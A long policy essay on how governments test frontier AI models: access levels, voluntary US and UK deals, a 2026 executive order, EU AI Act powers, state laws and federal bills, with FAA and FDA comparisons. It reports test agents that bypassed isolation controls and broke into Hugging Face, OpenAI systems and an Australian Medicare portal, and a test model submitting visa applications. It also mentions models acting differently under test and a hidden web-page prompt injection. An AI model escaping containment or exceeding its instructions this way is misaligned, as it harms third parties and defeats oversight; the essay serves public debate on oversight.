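Confirming that a model is safe is harder. A more skilled attacker might break safeguards that testers couldn't, and an agency can't know how much to trust the testers' result unless its staff are nearly as good as the attackers it is worried about. Thirty specialists might therefore be enough to catch a developer making false promises about its safeguards, but too few to assure the public that a new model is safe.

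## What government testers learn when developers decide the access

A testing body can only examine what it can access. ABC News compares AI testing with the crash tests run by the American road safety agency, which publishes the results. That agency can buy a car from a dealer and take it apart without asking the manufacturer. A frontier model, by contrast, usually stays on the developer's computers, and customers only exchange messages with it. In the United States and Britain, nearly all access beyond that is voluntary, and the developer may lawfully refuse, limit or withdraw it.

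### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What testers can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send questions and read the answers, as a customer would | How well the safeguards hold up against ordinary users |
| Reduced safeguards | Put the same questions to a version that seldom refuses | What the model is able to do |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples of their own | Abilities that questions alone don't bring out, and how easily further training removes the safeguards |
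| Weights and internal states | Examine the numbers that make up the model and those it computes as it works | Possible signs that the model behaves differently when someone is testing it |
| Training records | Read what the developer trained the model on, what it rewarded and what went wrong | Whether a high score came from memorised test questions, and whether there were accidents |
| Internal systems | Watch models at work inside the company | How models behave with real tools and permissions |

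The public interface works well for testing safeguards but is poorly suited to measuring ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a virus, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer.

Suppose a model gives useful answers to 3 of 100 dangerous questions with its safeguards on and to 70 with them off. The first result is a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer could get from the model. The second shows what a criminal could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. Testers who saw only the first result might think the model harmless and never ask how well the developer protects it from theft.

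Even a version of the model that never refuses may do badly at a task because its training included few similar tasks. Testers who can fine-tune it might find that a few hundred examples are enough to make it good at the task. A well-funded attacker who stole the model could fine-tune it in the same way.

Testers could learn more from a model's weights and internal states than from its answers. But researchers are still learning to interpret them, so even a tester with full access may not reach a firm conclusion. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Testers can avoid taking a copy by working on the developer's computers, but the developer may then be able to see which experiments they run.

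Deeper access to a model does not always give testers the shallower kinds of information. A tester who has the weights still can't easily work out what the developer rewarded during training. Testing a copy in a government laboratory also wouldn't show how the same model behaves inside the company, where it may have permission to write code and run experiments with little supervision.

Testing a model with reduced safeguards is also risky. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". They bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. A government that asks for such a version must be able to contain it, which gives a developer one legitimate reason to refuse.

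### Time and the right to publish

Testers also need enough time. Suppose a team needs 5 working days to connect its software to a new model and 10 to run its standard tests. With 20 days, it has 5 left to investigate surprising results, which is the work that depends most on the specialists' judgement. Cutting the total by a quarter, to 15 days, would leave no time for that work.

A warning before release lets the developer fix the model or delay it. After release, the developer can still change a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published. A drawback of early testing is that developers keep adjusting their models, so testers may approve one version while customers receive another.

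The public gains less from a finding if the testers are not allowed to publish it. A private warning can lead the developer to fix a fault, but it does not help voters judge the developer or the testers. An agreement that lets the developer check a draft for trade secrets also gives the developer a chance to press for milder wording.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed with several governments that states should help test new models before and after release. The pledges were not legally binding and did not specify which versions developers would provide or how long testers would have.

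Politico reported in April 2024 that UK AISI still lacked early access to most of the leading companies' new models. Companies had asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if testers found a problem. These were reasonable questions, but the pledges had not answered them, so a developer could release a model untested without clearly breaking its pledge.

Access improved in August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, American and British testers had jointly examined models from both companies before release. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had completed over 40 evaluations by then.

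This history supports the argument for partnership, since five large developers agreed to early testing though no law required it. The number of evaluations is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure how thorough they were. A day of automated questions and a month of testing a version of the model with reduced safeguards could each count as one evaluation.

### Thirty days at most

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a more formal procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, it works as follows:

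1. A developer chooses to submit a model.
2. Officials test its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day review window is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a release. The order also says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Mondaq's analysis treats the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

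The procedure relies on developers to submit their models, so the classified threshold cannot be applied to a model that nobody submits. The threshold also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside the 30-day review, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

Developers may find the request harder to refuse than its wording suggests. The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so officials have wide discretion over who gets a valuable product early. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already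 labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* also questions how voluntary such cooperation is. Informal pressure may get testers better access than the order provides. But a developer that yields to this pressure is responding to what particular officials might do, and the public cannot check whether those officials treat all developers alike.

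### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave agencies 60 days to write a detailed framework for these reviews. A White House official said they finished by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would see the details for the first time at a briefing that day. If the White House didn't publish the framework, companies it hadn't briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

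The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. Sam Altman chose to announce that OpenAI had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information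 on AI Testing Framework*.

The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, describes the list. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government cited national security and the confidentiality of the customer lists from which it had drawn the partners' names. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

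The dates suggest that officials were clearing partners for early access five weeks before they finished the framework, which fits Semafor's report that the framework would resemble reviews already under way. If so, the reviews worked to some extent without final rules, but the companies involved had no settled terms to hold officials to.

Some of the secrecy is defensible. A list of the organisations holding a powerful hacking model would help thieves, and a developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to justify keeping the public from knowing how long a review lasts or what officials do after a bad result.

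Secrecy about who took part also removes one of the main advantages of voluntary testing. Economists have shown that people can sometimes learn a lot from voluntary disclosure because they treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose four developers have models that rate 1, 2, 3 and 4 for safety, with 4 the safest. Each developer knows its own model's rating and can have testers confirm it publicly.

If four developers had models rated 1 to 4 and none took the test, the public would assume an average rating of 2.5. The developers rated 3 and 4 would therefore do better by taking it. The public would then assume an average of 1.5 for the remaining two, so the developer rated 2 would take the test as well, and the public could infer that the last model rated 1. But this reasoning works only if the public can see who did not take the test, which the American framework does not require anyone to reveal.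 It also fails when a developer might have skipped the test for a reason unrelated to safety.

### The American request about British testers

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

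Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* took this as a sign that the company was complying with the request. Anthropic also said it was working with the American government to give more domestic and foreign partners access as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report. These statements are consistent with compliance but do not prove that Anthropic withheld the model because of the request.

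UK AISI still had some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. An American official described the request as the administration's policy for "every new frontier model". Both accounts could be true if British testers received Astra after the Americans had reviewed it.

A request to wait is milder than a ban but can have nearly the same effect. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before its planned release and American agencies use their full 30 days. UK AISI would then have 5 days to test the model instead of 35. If the developer finished the model 30 days before release, UK AISI would have no time to test it before release.

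The American position had some merit, since a government has good reason to repair its own systems before more people gain access to a model that can find weaknesses in widely used software. But UK AISI had far more money and staff than CAISI, so delaying its access could also delay the discovery of a fault. The United States could have reduced this risk by letting both bodies test a model at the same time in a secure facility.

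On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without running afoul of the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the report. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it.

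The episode shows that a third party can interrupt access even when the tester and the developer are on good terms. British voters can pressure the ministers responsible for UK AISI, but they have no vote over the American officials who made the request. Those officials needed no new law to make or withdraw it, and they could make another at any time.

### The tester's dilemma

A testing body that relies on a developer's goodwill also has to consider how the developer will react to bad publicity. Let *F* be the value to the public of publishing an unfavourable finding. Let *V* be the value of all the future tests that the developer would otherwise allow, and *p* the chance that it will withdraw access because of the publication. Publishing benefits the public only if:

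*F* > *pV*

Suppose *F* = 10, *p* = 0.3 and *V* = 40. Publishing would gain the public 10 but lose it 12 on average (0.3 × 40), so a tester wholly loyal to the public would keep quiet, even if nobody had bribed it or offered it a job. It would publish only if the chance of losing access were below 25 percent (10 ÷ 40).

Testers may be able to get part of the benefit without the risk by warning the developer privately. If the warning led the developer to fix most of the fault, it might be worth 6 of the 10 points. Publishing as well would then add only 4, so testers would have even less reason to do it. Waiting to publish until the fault was fixed might anger the developer less, but customers would keep using the model in the meantime without knowing about the problem.

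Staying silent looks much worse as a policy than as a single decision. On the same figures, a tester that publishes now can expect a total of 38 (10 plus 70 percent of 40), against 40 if it stays silent just this once. But if half the value of future tests comes from telling the public about them, a tester that always stayed silent would keep only 20. The 38 is somewhat too high, because each later report would put access at risk again, but a policy of silence would probably still be worse.

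A tester that works with several developers is also more willing to publish a report that might offend one of them. If the future tests worth 40 were divided equally among four developers, offending one would put only 10 at risk. The expected loss from publishing would fall to 3, well below the gain of 10. This protection would disappear if the other three developers also withdrew in response to the report.

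A developer that withdraws access also risks public scrutiny, especially if it has praised outside testing. Altman told Axios in September that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable. OpenAI's policy paper also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. If OpenAI shut out UK AISI after a critical report, journalists and legislators would ask why.

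Government testers that depend on developers for access can still publish unfavourable findings about their models. UK AISI published such findings on leading models in August and September 2026. The September findings concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had voluntarily let it test before release. UK AISI published them while its access to other new models was in doubt.

Readers of published reports cannot tell how many findings a tester left out or how much it softened the rest. A better test would be whether developers gave UK AISI access to their next models for as long as before and with as few safeguards. A developer might respond to criticism by granting three days of access instead of three weeks, which outsiders would be less likely to notice than a refusal.

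Reports attributed CAISI's silence to orders, and the evidence does not suggest that angry developers caused it. ABC News noted that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A tester with secure access to models can still fail to inform the public if its own government will not let it publish.

### What testing before release misses

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for health data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September, at least 12 weeks after it happened. The government had reportedly learned of it from OpenAI, weeks after the company knew.

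According to news accounts, the breach was one of several that occurred while developers were testing their own models. Government testers who received a copy of the model later might have discovered that it could break into a website, or even that it tended to exceed its instructions, but not that it had already done so in Australia. To learn that, they would have needed the company's internal records or a prompt report from the company, so a lack of testing skill does not explain the delay.

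The victim of a breach can sometimes report it instead of the developer. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But a victim has to notice the intrusion first, and a small public agency may not keep or study the records that would reveal it. Even a careful agency may be unable to tell whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

Another government department learned about a model's behaviour from its developer. An American official said Anthropic had told the State Department that 20 visa applications it had received through a public website came from one of Anthropic's test models, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The model had submitted one in May and 19 in August. None were processed, and the model did not break into the department's systems.

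In October the White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting security incidents a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News noted that the announcement named no penalties and no way to check compliance. A week later CAISI and two other agencies published guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that developers should follow any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents, but that sharing details specific to AI is voluntary.

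The guidance could still help testers by giving developers a common idea of what to report. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. It also covers near misses, such as an agent almost escaping, which developers might otherwise not report.

Some serious events fall outside the definition of a control incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance treats an agent as instructed if an attacker planted commands in the material it was reading. Suppose a hidden message on a web page led an agent to copy a hospital's files. The hospital would suffer the same loss as if the agent had acted unprompted, but the event would not primarily count as a control incident. The developer would often have to work out whether the agent had been instructed or had acted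 unprompted, using records that only the developer held.

The White House AI task force was considering how to verify developers' safety claims independently. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said on 12 October that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action.

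## Would legal powers to compel access make oversight reliable?

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, so EU officials no longer have to rely on what developers choose to show them. Some American legislators want similar powers for the US government, and American regulators of aircraft and medicines have had strong powers of this kind for decades.

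### What the Commission may demand

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has four main powers to enforce these duties.

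1. **Information (Article 91).** It may demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Access (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
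3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It may require a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It may also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** It may fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access and giving misleading answers are both grounds for a fine.

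A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion for keeping the Commission's testers out. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a single penalty. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

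### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. These companies illustrate the best argument for compulsion, because a voluntary process had failed to reach them.

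The office also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

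Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator cannot compel a company to hand over information it does not have. It can require better records, but those help only with later incidents.

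In September the Commission was also still building its own secure environments for testing models, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported, and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. Until those environments are ready, the Commission may have to evaluate models on the developers' computers.

Using these powers against American companies also strains relations with the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, who argued that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. By early November the Commission had asked many questions,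 and Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow.

Ordinary citizens can do little to prompt an investigation. According to Help Net Security, the Act's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Employees and contractors can report concerns anonymously through a separate channel, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

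### When a model escapes from a test

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different reading from a Commission official, who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

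The Act's exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent attacking a real company is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an escape. A court may have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission can inspect a model that millions of people already use but not a more capable one that its developer is still testing. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could use the lawyers' argument to challenge such an evaluation in court.

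### New York and Illinois

American states have moved faster than Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and to report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

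The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The 72-hour limit also allows long delays. A company that takes six weeks to trace an attack to its own agent can report it six weeks and three days after it happened and still meet the deadline.

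Illinois's SB 315 has similar rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. It differs in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. This requirement goes further than California's voluntary scheme for private auditors. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials a right to test a model themselves, so the public in California and New York still depends largely on what developers write about their own work.

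### Three federal bills

Three bills pending in the House of Representatives in early December 2026 would have given federal officials new powers over frontier models. All three would lapse unless Congress passed them before its term ended on 3 January.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make pre-release reviews of AI models compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, and would need a new review after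 substantial changes.

The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies more on private overseers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see their unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

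The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, deals with emergencies. It would require large companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a shutdown or a milder restriction, and a company that defied the order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

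| Bill | Who receives access | Who decides | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | The NSA, through its recommendations | The developer may release the model once the time limit passes |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations, at any time; the Commerce Department receives reports | The Commerce Secretary | The model stays in use, and any emergency order expires after 45 or 90 days |
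| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before an incident; Homeland Security can subpoena records and inspect afterwards | The Homeland Security Secretary | The system keeps running, but an order already in force stays in force |

The last column matters because agencies are often short of staff or under political pressure. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but the request would count as refused if the department didn't respond within five days. Delay would therefore leave an existing order in place, but it would benefit the developer if officials had not yet issued one. Most of the company's duties would also depend on the department first writing rules, so an administration that opposed the law could weaken it by missing the 90-day deadline for writing them.

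The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from officials with grudges, which is a reasonable aim after the administration's dispute with Anthropic. But if the Commerce Secretary declined to act, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

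The safety standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also leaves much to judgement. The bill treats a risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. If expected losses were simply weighed against benefits, a model that promised $20 billion in benefits would pass despite a one in ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Private verifiers would apply this standard first, although the public should decide how much risk to accept. The bill also lets officials raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power and spending that bring a developer under the law, so it could miss dangerous models that become cheaper to train.

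The Kill Switch Act has a gap similar to the one in Europe. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only companies that offer the technology to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the attack no longer counted as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment and the agents had left it. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control over a frontier model, with no general exception for tests.

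The public and journalists would see little of the information produced under the Kill Switch Act, because federal, state and local freedom of information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submitted. Congress would receive a report on each emergency order, so voters would have to rely on legislators to tell them whether the department had used its power well.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

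As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office said this clause was aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. An earlier draft, from June, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

Supporters of preemption want to spare developers fifty sets of rules. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, objected to the June draft because it would turn the states' "current floor" into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports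 that a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If the law set a ceiling on how strict states could be, New York could no longer require a report within 72 hours. If it set a floor, New York could keep its rule, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to shorten its deadline.

Having several enforcers also makes it less likely that a violation goes unpunished. If federal officials would act on 60 percent of violations and New York's would independently act on 50 percent, at least one of them would act on 80 percent. Removing New York would lower this to 60 percent. The FRONTIER Act would preserve some of this protection by letting state attorneys general enforce many of the federal duties. But a state could not add a duty that Congress had overlooked, which matters because the problems in this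 field change every few months.

In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that give people stronger protections than the federal law. She had not published the new text by 26 November. Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that her version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

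### The inspectors on Boeing's payroll

Few regulators have stronger powers than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it, and the FAA can inspect factories and ground a whole fleet. But it has too few engineers to check every part, so the law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

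The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. A single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. This flaw contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including the safety assessments connected with MCAS. Boeing had also made MCAS considerably more powerful without key FAA staff knowing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked to assess it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who represented the FAA.

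The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, described these employees as having a conflict of interest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Four of the authorised employees knew about this test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure.

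The FAA also hesitated to use the powers it had kept. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

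Defenders of delegation can point out that American airlines had an exceptionally good safety record in the years when the FAA relied on delegation most. The grounding also shows that a legal power can constrain a company when an agency uses it, because Boeing could not return the aircraft to service in the United States for 20 months, until the FAA had approved its changes. In December 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

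An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could repeat the FAA's mistakes. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, because officials could license only organisations that had shown they were independent of the industry. But the verifiers would still get their business from the companies they examined. Officials who received only the verifiers' conclusions might not notice that a developer had made a model more powerful after the assessment.

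### Medicines approved just before a deadline

The FDA, the American drug regulator, makes the final decision on new drugs itself and does not approve a drug if the company refuses to supply its data. Its experience is more useful as evidence about time limits. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to finish most reviews by fixed deadlines, at first six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others.

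In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether this had made approvals less safe. They modelled the timing of decisions on new drugs approved since 1950 and found that the deadlines had concentrated approvals in the weeks just before them. For drugs submitted since January 1993, they compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The table shows their original results.

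| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times later left the market for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply about 10 in 100 for drugs approved just before the deadline. But the confidence intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare.

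FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own figures did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and said the main pattern remained. So the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact figures in the table. In 2012 Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines, this time counting withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

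Rushed reviews are one possible explanation, but drugs with worrying results may simply take longer to review, so more of them would come up for a decision near the deadline even if nobody hurried. Deadlines also get useful drugs to patients sooner, a benefit that a study of safety problems leaves out.

### What happens when time runs out

If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug, but under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the review ran late. Reviewers who found something worrying on the last day would have to make a recommendation without enough evidence or lose their chance to make one. They could face more pressure than FDA reviewers, who had months instead of weeks.

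Developers could also submit models faster than the NSA can review them. Suppose the NSA could complete two reviews a month but developers submitted three models. The wait would grow until it reached the 60-day limit, and after that an average of one model in three would reach the public without a completed review. Developers change their models often, so the requirement to review substantial changes could produce such a backlog even with only five companies. A developer could also gain by answering the NSA's questions slowly.

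Congress could remove that incentive by starting the review period only when the developer had supplied everything the reviewers needed. The FDA does something similar when it refuses to accept an incomplete application. Congress could also forbid release until the review was complete, but then an understaffed or hostile agency could block a safe model indefinitely. As a compromise, Congress could let the developer release the model after 60 days while the NSA continued its review and kept the power to order changes or a withdrawal. This compromise would not work for models whose weights the developer had published.

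### What compulsion adds and what it may cost

The strongest reason for legal powers is that voluntary testing misses the developers who most need examining, because a company that has skipped its safety tests has more reason to refuse than one that has done them well. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but it still has to comply with the AI Act, on which the code is based.

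A legal right of access would also make it easier for testers to publish unfavorable findings, because a developer could not lawfully retaliate by withdrawing access. For this benefit, testers would also need a legal right to publish.

Critics of compulsion worry that companies will disclose only what the law requires. Suppose a regulator wants to know ten facts about each of five developers. Four of them voluntarily share eight facts each, and the fifth shares none, so the regulator learns 32 of the 50. A new law then requires every developer to disclose six, and the first four cut back to six on their lawyers' advice. The regulator now learns only 30 facts, but six of them are about the developer that had shared none. Whether the public gains depends on how dangerous that developer's models are compared with the others'.

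The four cooperative developers might also keep sharing more than the law requires with a body that cannot punish them. UK AISI could remain such a body even if Parliament gave a separate team of inspectors the power to compel access.

Minimal compliance is easier under a law with a fixed list of disclosures than under one that, like the AI Act, lets officials ask for whatever they need. The broader power is useful only to officials who know what to ask for. The FAA could have demanded the results of Boeing's 2012 simulator test at any time during certification, but its engineers would have had to know the test existed.
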